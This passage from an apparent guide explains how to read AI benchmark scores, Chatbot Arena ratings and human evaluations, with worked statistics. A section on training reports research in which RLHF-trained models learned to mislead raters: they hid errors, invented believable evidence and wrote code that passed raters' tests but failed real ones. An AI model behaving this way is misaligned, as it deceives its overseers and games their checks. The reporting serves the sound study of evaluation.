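The top three systems kept their places under both rules. Warp fell four places under one rule and rose seven under the other, but these changes are weak evidence about Warp because the systems ranked 4th to 15th in the last column are within 0.8 points of each other, or about four tasks at most. The rise in scores is more important, because a buyer who needs a system that solves 85% of such tasks would reject the top three on their original scores but accept them all under the strictest filter.

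### Deciding exclusions after seeing the results

Removing faulty items can itself bias a score if the developer looks for faults only among the items the model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 395 of 500 items right, or 79%. Its developer examines the 105 failures, finds 25 faulty items and removes them, which raises the score to 395 out of 475, or 83.2%. If faults are just as common among the successes, which nobody examined, about 94 of those 395 items are faulty too. Removing them as well leaves 301 out of 381, which is 79% again.

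Both audits are open to some of this bias. OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts, and Wang and colleagues' agent had access to recordings of models at work when it flagged tasks for the new rankings. Wang and colleagues tested whether the agent was just flagging tasks that models had failed. On most of the benchmarks they compared, a substantial share of its major findings were on tasks that the model had passed. The agent was therefore not just flagging failures, but it may still have examined failed attempts more closely.

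A tester can limit the problem by writing the exclusion rule before running the models, hiding the results from the people who apply it, and removing the same items for every model. OpenAI partly did this. Its engineers judged each task before seeing the automated analysis, but they judged only tasks the filter had already picked. A reader should look for the score both with and without the excluded items. If a developer gives only the score without them, and explains the exclusions by pointing to its own model's failures, the original score is safer to use.

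### Sample size

Once the counting rules are clear, the reader can work out the sampling error with the standard-error formula used earlier, which takes only a few steps to derive. Score each item 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let p be the chance of a success. The average of the squared scores is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so the variance of one item's score is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of n independent items add up to np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the pass rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

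SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 79% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21/500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is 79% ± 3.6 points. For the 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval runs from 77% to 83%. The broken tasks leave a much wider range, from 70% to 100%.

The formula understates uncertainty for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of benchmark results with known true scores. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did so even less often. The formula also gives a standard error of zero when a model gets every item right, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. For 27 right answers out of 30, the usual interval runs from 79% to 101%, beyond the maximum possible score.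 Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software. The Wilson interval for this example is 74% to 97%.

The formula also assumes that items are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. If items come in groups of m, and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 500 items in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 1.8 points to 3.0. Miller calculated standard errors that allow for such groups on real results from two reading benchmarks. They were 3.05 times the usual ones for DROP, but only 1.10 times for RACE-H.

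*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of taking many problems from few sources. It drew samples from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each mathematics problem by changing details in a template. The score's standard deviation across samples was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. In the 10-template samples, ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score just 51% of the time. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, because tasks from the same project were only slightly alike. Readers therefore need to know the number of passages, templates or projects as well as the number of items. When there are few groups, intervals corrected using only the test's own results still miss the target score too often. Resampling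 whole templates raised the 51% to only 85%.

### Comparing two models on the same items

On benchmark 1, Model A scored 82% and Model B scored 80%. Suppose the benchmark has 500 independent items, so A got 410 right and B got 400. If the two models had answered separate sets of items, the variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.80 × 0.20/500), or 2.5 points. The 95% interval for A's lead would be −2.9 to 6.9 points, so B could well be the better model.

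But both models answered the same items. An item that is easy or hard for both adds nothing to the difference between them, so only the items on which they disagree matter. Miller recommends taking the difference in scores on each item and calculating the standard error of those differences. For right-or-wrong items, let b be the number that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. The paired standard error is then approximately:

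SE<sub>paired</sub> = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The published totals show that b − c is 10, but not how large b and c are. If A alone got 15 items right and B alone got 5, the standard error is 0.9 points and the interval for A's lead runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points, which is reasonable evidence that A is better on this kind of item. If the numbers are 50 and 40, the published scores are the same, but the standard error is 1.9 points and the interval runs from −1.7 to 5.7, which is too wide to show whether A is better.

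A reader therefore needs the result for each item. Some benchmarks publish these results, and Qiu found 135 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, each with a list of the tasks it had solved. A report can also give the correlation between the two models' item scores, which lets a reader calculate the paired error as √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2 × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub> × correlation). If the report gives neither, the buyer has only the wider interval and should treat A's two-point lead on benchmark 1 as inconclusive.

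## Reading leaderboards built from human votes

The buyer comparing Models A and B will probably also find ratings based on human votes. The best known come from Chatbot Arena, a public voting website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. Models on the site face different prompts and opponents, so the buyer can't compare them item by item the way they can with benchmark scores.

### How votes become ratings

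A model's share of won votes depends on its opponents. A model that wins 60% of its votes against weak models may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Chatbot Arena allows for this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single rating, R. The chance that model i beats model j depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>j</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>)

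If model i is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10<sup>−0.25</sup> is 0.562, the chance of a win is 1/(1 + 0.562), or about 64%. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of votes, an edge few users would notice. A 400-point lead means winning 91%.

The site's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It starts with trial ratings, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities they give to each vote's actual result, and adjusts the ratings until this total is as high as possible. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, to handle ties, the site counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss.

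A rating of 1,400 is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings from the same leaderboard. Adding 50 points to every rating would not change the predicted probability of any model beating another, so the operators have to fix one model's rating to set the scale. In the data that Huang and colleagues studied, that model was Mixtral 8x7B, with a rating of 1,114.

People often call these numbers Elo ratings, after the system used in chess. Elo gives recent games more weight, whereas the site now gives old and new votes the same weight, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026). Equal weighting makes sense only if the models don't change.

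### Comparing models that never met

Suppose Model A beats Model C in 76% of votes, which puts A 200 points ahead, and Model B beats C in 64%, which puts B 100 points ahead. Then A should be 100 points ahead of B and win 64% of the votes between them, even if no visitor has seen the two together. The leaderboard relies heavily on such indirect comparisons. In a log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, only 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs had at least 50 votes with a clear winner.

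Each link in a chain of comparisons adds error. With 1,000 decisive votes between two evenly matched models, the 95% interval for the gap between them is about ±22 points. If models A and B each have 1,000 votes against C and none against each other, the variances add, and the interval for A's lead over B grows to about ±30 points. If no votes connect two groups of models, or if one group wins every vote against the other, the formula can't place them on the same scale.

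Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used the same log to check whether two models' results against shared opponents predict the direct votes between them. For models from different developers, the predicted odds closely matched the odds from direct votes. For related models, direct votes were more one-sided than predicted. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. This is probably because near-copies give similar answers, so voters decide on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order. It matters more to a customer deciding whether to upgrade to a new version of a model, for whom direct votes between the old and new versions are a better guide.

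### Whose preferences a rating describes

Chatbot Arena's voters are people who chose to visit the site, and they also write the test questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) say that its users lean towards software developers, which may lead to too many puzzles and mathematics problems. One released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time, and the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. At the time of the audit, a prompt could not exceed 12,000 characters, so a hospital would have learned little from the leaderboard about how well a model summarizes long patient records.

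The operators decide which models a visitor sees. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), a public model appeared more often if its rating was high or uncertain. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described models' chances of appearing as "typically uniform", with adjustments such as extra appearances for new or leading models. Since July 2025, the operators have also given less weight to votes involving frequently shown models. They say this keeps the ratings unbiased however often each model appears. But the weighting can't correct for who visits or what they ask.

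The operators also choose which votes to count. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one filter thins out very common prompts, removing about 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which the visitor tried to learn a model's name, which account for less than 4%. Since September 2025, a third filter has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

In May 2026, the operators began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which they had been turning into battles. These chats had longer, harder prompts and more coding. The operators found that the votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat, so they added terms to the formula to remove both biases.

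The resulting rating reflects how often people who chose to visit the site preferred a model's answers to those of the other models there, on prompts those people wrote. It also depends on the filters and weights the operators apply.

A narrower leaderboard can match the buyer's needs more closely. Since November 2025, Arena has had separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and healthcare, and one for the most expert-level 5.5% of prompts. These rankings use fewer votes, so their intervals are wider. People who vote on medical prompts also aren't necessarily clinicians, and voters in any field may not recognize a correct answer.

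### The audit by Singh and colleagues

The audit began after researchers at Cohere, a company that builds language models, noticed that visitors rarely saw its model Aya Expanse. They asked the operators about this in November 2024 and learned that some developers were testing several private versions of their models. Cohere led the audit, with co-authors from universities and a non-profit institute. The Decoder pointed out that the practices Cohere criticized may put it at a disadvantage.

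The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the records were public, but the operators remove private models from the data they release. To find those models, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. If a model's answers consistently named one company, they assigned the model to it. They acknowledge that this method could misassign some models.

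"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could withdraw the variants it didn't like and publish only the score of the one it released.

The researchers used a simulation to estimate how much this could raise a rating. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Both estimates depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. They never saw the scores of Meta's variants, so neither estimate measures what Meta gained.

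They also tested the effect on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had an interval of roughly ±20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. But a developer allowed to keep only the better score could have gained those 17 points without improving the model. Two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. We calculate from the published intervals that this 38-point gap is only just larger than chance would usually produce.

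Some companies also got much more exposure than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. Eighty-three open-weight models (models anyone can download) together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives, and each private variant brings in more prompts.

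To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model on data containing 0%, 30% and 70% Chatbot Arena conversations. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112%. The gain didn't carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge test, where the score fell slightly from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

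The last complaint was about removed models. The operators listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. If prompts change after a model leaves, its old results no longer show how it would do on the new ones. In a simulation with four models and shifting prompts, removing one model halfway through changed the whole ranking. In another, with seven models, limiting which pairs could be compared put four of them in the wrong places. The researchers chose the models' strengths and pairings in these simulations, so the results show that such errors can happen but don't measure how large they were on the real leaderboard.

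### The operators' reply

Arena disputed most of the main claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but not the figure of 27 Meta variants. The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS version still includes that figure.

Arena responded to the charge of an unstated policy by saying that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The rules, which Willison (2024) quoted that April, allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But the quoted passage doesn't mention testing many variants of one model. It was apparently less clear that developers could do this, and Arena promised in its reply to say so explicitly.

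Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more models. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as xAI or OpenAI. Arena said exposure was unequal because it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

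Arena disputed the size of the gain, objecting that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would mean winning 51.6% of votes against an equally good model. The gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. Arena also pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlapped.

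New votes remove the part of a gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the variant that best suits the site's voters. Arena considers this choice a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will fit their models to one website. How much the remaining gain matters to a buyer depends on how closely the company's own users resemble the site's voters.

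Two of the objections concern how to describe the data. Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not the 8.8% it attributed to the researchers, because the lower figure left out open-weight models. The paper's shares for both kinds of open model add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree. Arena was also right that the 112% gain came from a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so that result doesn't show how much a model would gain in human votes.

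### What the rules allow now

The leaderboard's operators had already tightened their rules once that April, after Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick customized to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

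The later changes are spread across LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the changelog, the April 2026 policy, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which was the policy online in late October 2026.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The operators keep a public list of models retired from battles |
| July 2025 | They promise to release every vote behind the public leaderboard |
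| September 2025 | A model tested privately before release is labeled "preliminary" until enough new votes come in |
| April 2026 | A developer that wants a public rating before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and must do so within two weeks |
| October 2026 | Developers may still test multiple private variants, with no fixed limit, and only they see the results |

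In their reply to the audit, the operators planned to label models only from developers that tested more than 10 variants at once, and to keep the label on each model until it had 2,000 new votes. The actual label covers every privately tested model, which is stricter, but it stays until a model has "enough fresh votes", which is harder to check. In the current policy, the operators promise to release "a fraction of the data" and don't repeat the earlier pledge to release every vote.

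LMArena still has not set a fixed limit on private variants or banned the withdrawal of scores, the two most important changes Singh and colleagues requested. Private testing is also common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public models.

### How few votes can change a ranking

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the model in first place. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two closely ranked models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the ratings. On one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th.

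Such upsets have a large effect because a vote pulls more on a rating when the result is more surprising. If the formula gives a model an 85% chance of winning and it loses, the vote pulls its rating down by 0.85 units, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

Removing 18 of 10,501 votes changed the top model on the site's leaderboard for web development. Changing the top model on MT-bench, a smaller comparison in which experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and careful questions made MT-bench's ranking harder to change. But MT-bench compared only six models, and wider gaps between them could have had the same effect.

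Exactly those two votes would not be lost by accident. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that changing a few votes at random barely affected the overall ranking. Making one model overtake another by more than the confidence intervals took, on average, 13 times as many targeted changes as simply overtaking it. The two-vote result therefore shows that the top two models were practically tied, but it is much weaker evidence about models 100 points apart. The paper also found that removing an influential model can reorder many others, which supports the complaint about retired models.

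Dishonest voters are a bigger worry because they can choose their votes to change a model's rank. In experiments with about 1.7 million past votes, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that adding hundreds of rigged votes could raise a model's rank. Later that year, the operators added a filter for abnormal voting, which should make this harder. Careless votes can also distort rankings, and Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

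### Adjusting for length and style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings and lists. Arena's style control tries to separate these effects from the rest of the answer's appeal. For each battle, it measures how the two answers differ in length and formatting, and adds these differences to the Bradley-Terry formula. It then estimates the ratings and the style effects together from the same votes. The adjusted ratings predict how often one model would beat another if their answers had the same length and formatting.

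Suppose Model A wins 60% of its votes against Model B, a 70-point lead, but A's answers are twice as long. If votes across the site suggest that doubling the length is worth 30 points, A's adjusted lead is 40 points, or 56% of votes.

The adjustment treats padding and useful detail alike. If A's answers are longer because they include a warning that B left out, the adjustment may take away credit that A deserves. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, the operators found that style had a different effect on answers based on web searches, and turned the adjustment off by default on the search leaderboard. A buyer whose staff will read every answer should look at both ratings. If A leads only without the adjustment, the buyer should read some of A's answers to see what the extra length contains.

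### What to ask before using a rating

Suppose Model A has a rating of 1,420 ± 20 and a "preliminary" label, and Model B has 1,400 ± 6. A 20-point lead means A wins about 53% of the votes between them. If the errors are independent, the interval for the lead is 20 ± √(20² + 6²), or about −1 to 41 points, so the two could be equally good.

The buyer should also check that both ratings come from the same leaderboard, date and style setting, and that each is for the version on sale. Until at least April 2026, a developer could choose the system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) for a public model on the site, so a customer using different instructions may get different answers. A's label shows that its developer tested it privately, so the buyer should ask how many variants the developer tried and not rely on the rating until the label disappears.

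Neither rating shows that a model is good enough for the job, because two bad models can also be 20 points apart. A hospital could learn more by asking its own clinicians to compare answers to its own prompts without seeing the models' names. About 100 independent, decisive votes would give it an 80% chance of detecting a true 64% preference. Detecting a 53% preference would take more than 2,000 votes. If the hospital can't collect that many, it could reasonably treat the two models as tied and choose the cheaper one.

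## Allowing for what raters do not know

When a hospital asks its clinicians to compare two models' answers, it learns which answers they approve of. But clinicians sometimes approve of wrong answers, and some models' mistakes are harder to spot than others'. A model whose mistakes are hard to spot can therefore get a higher rating than a more accurate model.

### Taste, random error and shared ignorance

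Some disagreements between raters are about taste. Two clinicians may find the same facts in a patient summary, but one may like that it is short while the other wants more background. Neither is mistaken, so the hospital should report how the votes split, or count only the votes of the staff who will read the summaries.

Other disagreements come from random error, such as when a tired rater skips a line or clicks the wrong button. These mistakes differ from rater to rater, so they tend to cancel out when the hospital averages many ratings.

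Raters who are ignorant of the same fact may not disagree at all. Suppose a panel of clinicians rates a summary recommending two drugs that interact badly, and few clinicians outside one specialty know about the interaction. Most of the panel will miss the fault, and the summary will get a high average rating.

A simple formula shows what extra raters can achieve. Treat each rater's mark as the mark the answer deserves, plus an error that all raters share, plus an error of the rater's own. If the raters' own errors are independent, the error variance of the average of n marks is:

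σ²<sub>shared</sub> + σ²<sub>own</sub>/n

Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, the error all raters share has a standard deviation of 5 points and each rater's own error has a standard deviation of 10. The typical error of the average rating is then 11.2 points with one rater, 5.4 with 25 and 5.0 with 1,000. Using 1,000 raters costs 40 times as much as using 25 and reduces the error by less than half a point.

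Researchers often report agreement between raters as a sign that the ratings are sound. The share of identical ratings can mislead, because two raters who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for larger panels with missing ratings.

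Neither measure compares the ratings with the truth, so raters who share a false belief can score a perfect 1. Raters can also agree because they share a scoring guide. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, scored 4,134 chatbot answers for whether comforting words had taken the place of useful advice. They point out that two co-authors who developed a scoring guide together will agree "almost by construction", so they hired two outside raters to score 191 of the answers. The outside raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with the authors. This is good evidence that other people can apply the guide, but it can't show that the guide's criteria are the right ones.

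Raters can also give the same score for different reasons. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes three evaluators who gave the same score to a chatbot's answer about AI in public schools. One thought the answer was out of date, another that it was incomplete, and the third that it was off topic.

### When the less accurate model gets more approval

Suppose Model A answers 70% of the hospital's questions correctly and Model B answers 60%. Clinicians accept 95% of the right answers from either model. They also accept 30% of A's wrong answers and 65% of B's, which are more persuasive.

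| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that clinicians accept | 70% × 95% = 66.5% | 60% × 95% = 57.0% |
| Wrong answers that clinicians accept | 30% × 30% = 9.0% | 40% × 65% = 26.0% |
| Total approval | 75.5% | 83.0% |

B is 10 points less accurate than A, but clinicians approve B's answers 7.5 points more often. Nearly a third of the B answers they approve are wrong.

Adding raters can make the problem worse. Suppose 11 clinicians judge each answer, the majority decides, and each clinician independently has a 65% chance of accepting any wrong answer from B. The majority then accepts 85% of B's wrong answers, 8% of A's, and nearly all the right answers from both. Approval becomes 72% for A and 94% for B, so B's false lead grows from 7.5 points to about 22.

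If the clinicians all make the same mistakes, a larger panel would not correct them. The clinicians would agree on every one of B's answers and be wrong about 29% of them.

### Correcting approval for accepted mistakes

Let q be the share of a model's answers that are right, P its approval rate, s the rate at which raters accept its right answers, and f the rate at which they accept its wrong ones. Approval comes from both kinds of answer:

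P = qs + (1 − q)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives P − f = q(s − f), so:

q = (P − f) / (s − f)

For A, this gives (0.755 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 70%. For B, it gives (0.83 − 0.65)/(0.95 − 0.65), or 60%. This restores the correct order, with A above B.

The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the acceptance rates from answers that people have already labeled right or wrong. Both papers call s the "sensitivity" and 1 − f the "specificity".

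To measure f, the hospital can mix questions with known answers into the ordinary ones, without telling the clinicians which they are, and count how many of each model's wrong answers the clinicians accept. Collecting 100 wrong answers would take about 333 such questions for A and 250 for B. The questions should resemble the hospital's real ones, because clinicians may miss more mistakes on unfamiliar topics.

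The hospital has to measure f separately for each model. If it used A's 30% for both, it would estimate B's accuracy at 81.5%, well above A's 70%. Using the average of the two rates, 47.5%, would give 59% for A and 75% for B, an even larger error. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both approval rates and divides both by the same number, so it widens the gap between them but can't change their order.

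Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data, using two AI judges to grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. In mathematics, s − f was fairly similar for the two models. In biology, one judge had an s − f of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it was barely more likely to accept Gemma's right answers than wrong ones. A correction that used the same acceptance rates for both models gave the less accurate model a confident lead.

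Even with separate rates, the correction is imprecise when s − f is small, because it divides any error in P by s − f. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 ordinary ratings for each model, plus ratings of 100 right and 100 wrong answers. By our calculation, the 95% interval is about 70% ± 7 points for A and 60% ± 17 points for B. A's 10-point lead has a margin of ±19 points, which is too wide to show which model is better.

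Experts could instead check 200 randomly chosen answers from each model and count the right ones. A's lead would then have a margin of error of about ±9 points. In this example, the count is better than the correction if the hospital can get answers to its own questions checked this way. The correction is more useful when raters are good at spotting mistakes, or when the only questions with known answers come from somewhere else.

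Fiedler also tests a method called PPI++ that combines the two approaches. It starts with the share of expert-checked answers that were right, then adds a fraction of the difference between the approval rate on all answers and the approval rate on the checked ones. If approval is only weakly related to accuracy, the fraction is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the original share. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time, even with poor judges. But it generally needs checked answers from every model in the comparison.

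### How training can make mistakes more convincing

Developers often train chatbots on human ratings. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that look right to raters, including wrong ones.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies the case in which raters see only part of what a model did. A model trained on such ratings may make its work look better than it is, for example by hiding error messages ("deceptive inflation"), or put effort into impressing raters at the expense of the task ("overjustification"). The analysis is mainly theoretical, so it shows what can happen but not how often raters are misled.

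Later that year, Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran an experiment with real raters, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages, using one reward based on people's judgments of similar answers and another based on Chatbot Arena votes. They trained a second small model to write programs. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded this model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

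They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per dataset, some written before training and some after, without knowing which version had written them. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in approval |
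|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The researchers counted accepted mistakes only on questions that both versions got wrong, so a difference in questions can't explain the increase in accepted mistakes. Reduced effort by raters doesn't explain it either, since readers used the full three minutes for both versions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained one. When the researchers rewarded truly correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the model misled raters far less often.

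The reading model learned to argue consistently for a wrong answer and to invent more believable evidence. Before training, it sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program.

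These models were far weaker than current ones, and the raters worked under tight time limits, so the effect may not be the same size for current models or for raters with more time. But the experiment shows that f can rise sharply between two versions of the same model, so the hospital should measure f again if its supplier updates Model B.

### What sways raters

In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, three academics in communication technology judged four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds. They tended to give higher marks to long answers with many references, even when the references were outdated or irrelevant. They also confused the marking criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness because it lacked depth.

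Some questions in the last round were about things that don't exist. One was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini said there was no such charter but listed changes anyway, based on other documents. None of the evaluators objected. They may have thought the opening correction was enough, and the two analysts who called the answer misleading were also making a judgment. With so few people and no statistical estimates, Oliveira and colleagues can show how raters go wrong but can't measure how often they do.

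*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's reputation affects what users think of it. Each of 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models to make an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent humorous acronyms. Beforehand, each saw a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. Some people using GPT-3.5, for example, read that it was GPT-5.

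People who had seen an exaggerated description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen an unflattering one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on the model, and the description had no significant effect on it.

The researchers then looked for predictors of the change in each person's impression. In the results below, a coefficient of 0.5 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor went with a rise of half a standard deviation in the impression.

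| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The coefficients for quality were not statistically significant, but the measure of quality was noisy, which would partly hide any real effect. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with people's at only about 0.30, roughly as well as people's grades correlated with each other. The coefficients also concern changes in impressions, so quality may still affect how highly users rate a model overall.

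Morabito and colleagues argue that public leaderboards partly measure raters' expectations too. Their evidence is indirect, because their participants knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using. Blind voting on Chatbot Arena should remove most of the effect, unless voters recognize a model by its style. The hospital's own blind comparison should do the same, but a satisfaction survey won't if staff know which model they use.

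### Remedies that use people

Hiding the models' names won't help clinicians spot a wrong dose. The main ways to reduce shared ignorance differ in cost and in the errors they leave behind:

| Remedy | Main cost | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert raters | Scarce and expensive time | Experts with the same training can miss the same fault |
| Reference answers | Someone has to write and check them | A wrong reference misleads every rater |
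| More time and better tools | Fewer ratings per hour | Raters check only what they think to check |
| An option to abstain | Missing ratings on hard questions | Raters who are confidently wrong don't abstain |
| Models of rater reliability | Several ratings per answer | The model can treat a shared mistake as the truth |
| AI judges | Human ratings to test the judge | The judge may favor some models |

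Experts are the obvious choice for specialist questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company Forum AI built from several hundred hours of expert interviews. In a test on news answers, two experts separately sorted the cited sources into six types, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.83. Their agreement was 0.72 on whether answers were politically neutral and 0.65 on which way answers leaned, just below the company's minimum of 0.67.

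A third expert settled disagreements, and the resulting consensus became the standard for judging everything else. The paper acknowledges that expert consensus isn't objective truth and that an equally qualified panel might have reached different conclusions. The company hasn't yet reported results for its factual accuracy checks, which a hospital would care about most.

Reference answers can help experts as well as other raters. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to judge five models' answers to 3,800 medical questions, using reference answers from a widely used set of study flashcards. On the 200 questions that all ten rated, pairs of physicians still agreed only 84.1% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. Agreement might have been lower without the references, but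 a wrong reference could also have led the whole panel to the same mistake. The rating took a lot of work, since nine of the physicians each had 1,000 questions to judge, with five answers per question.

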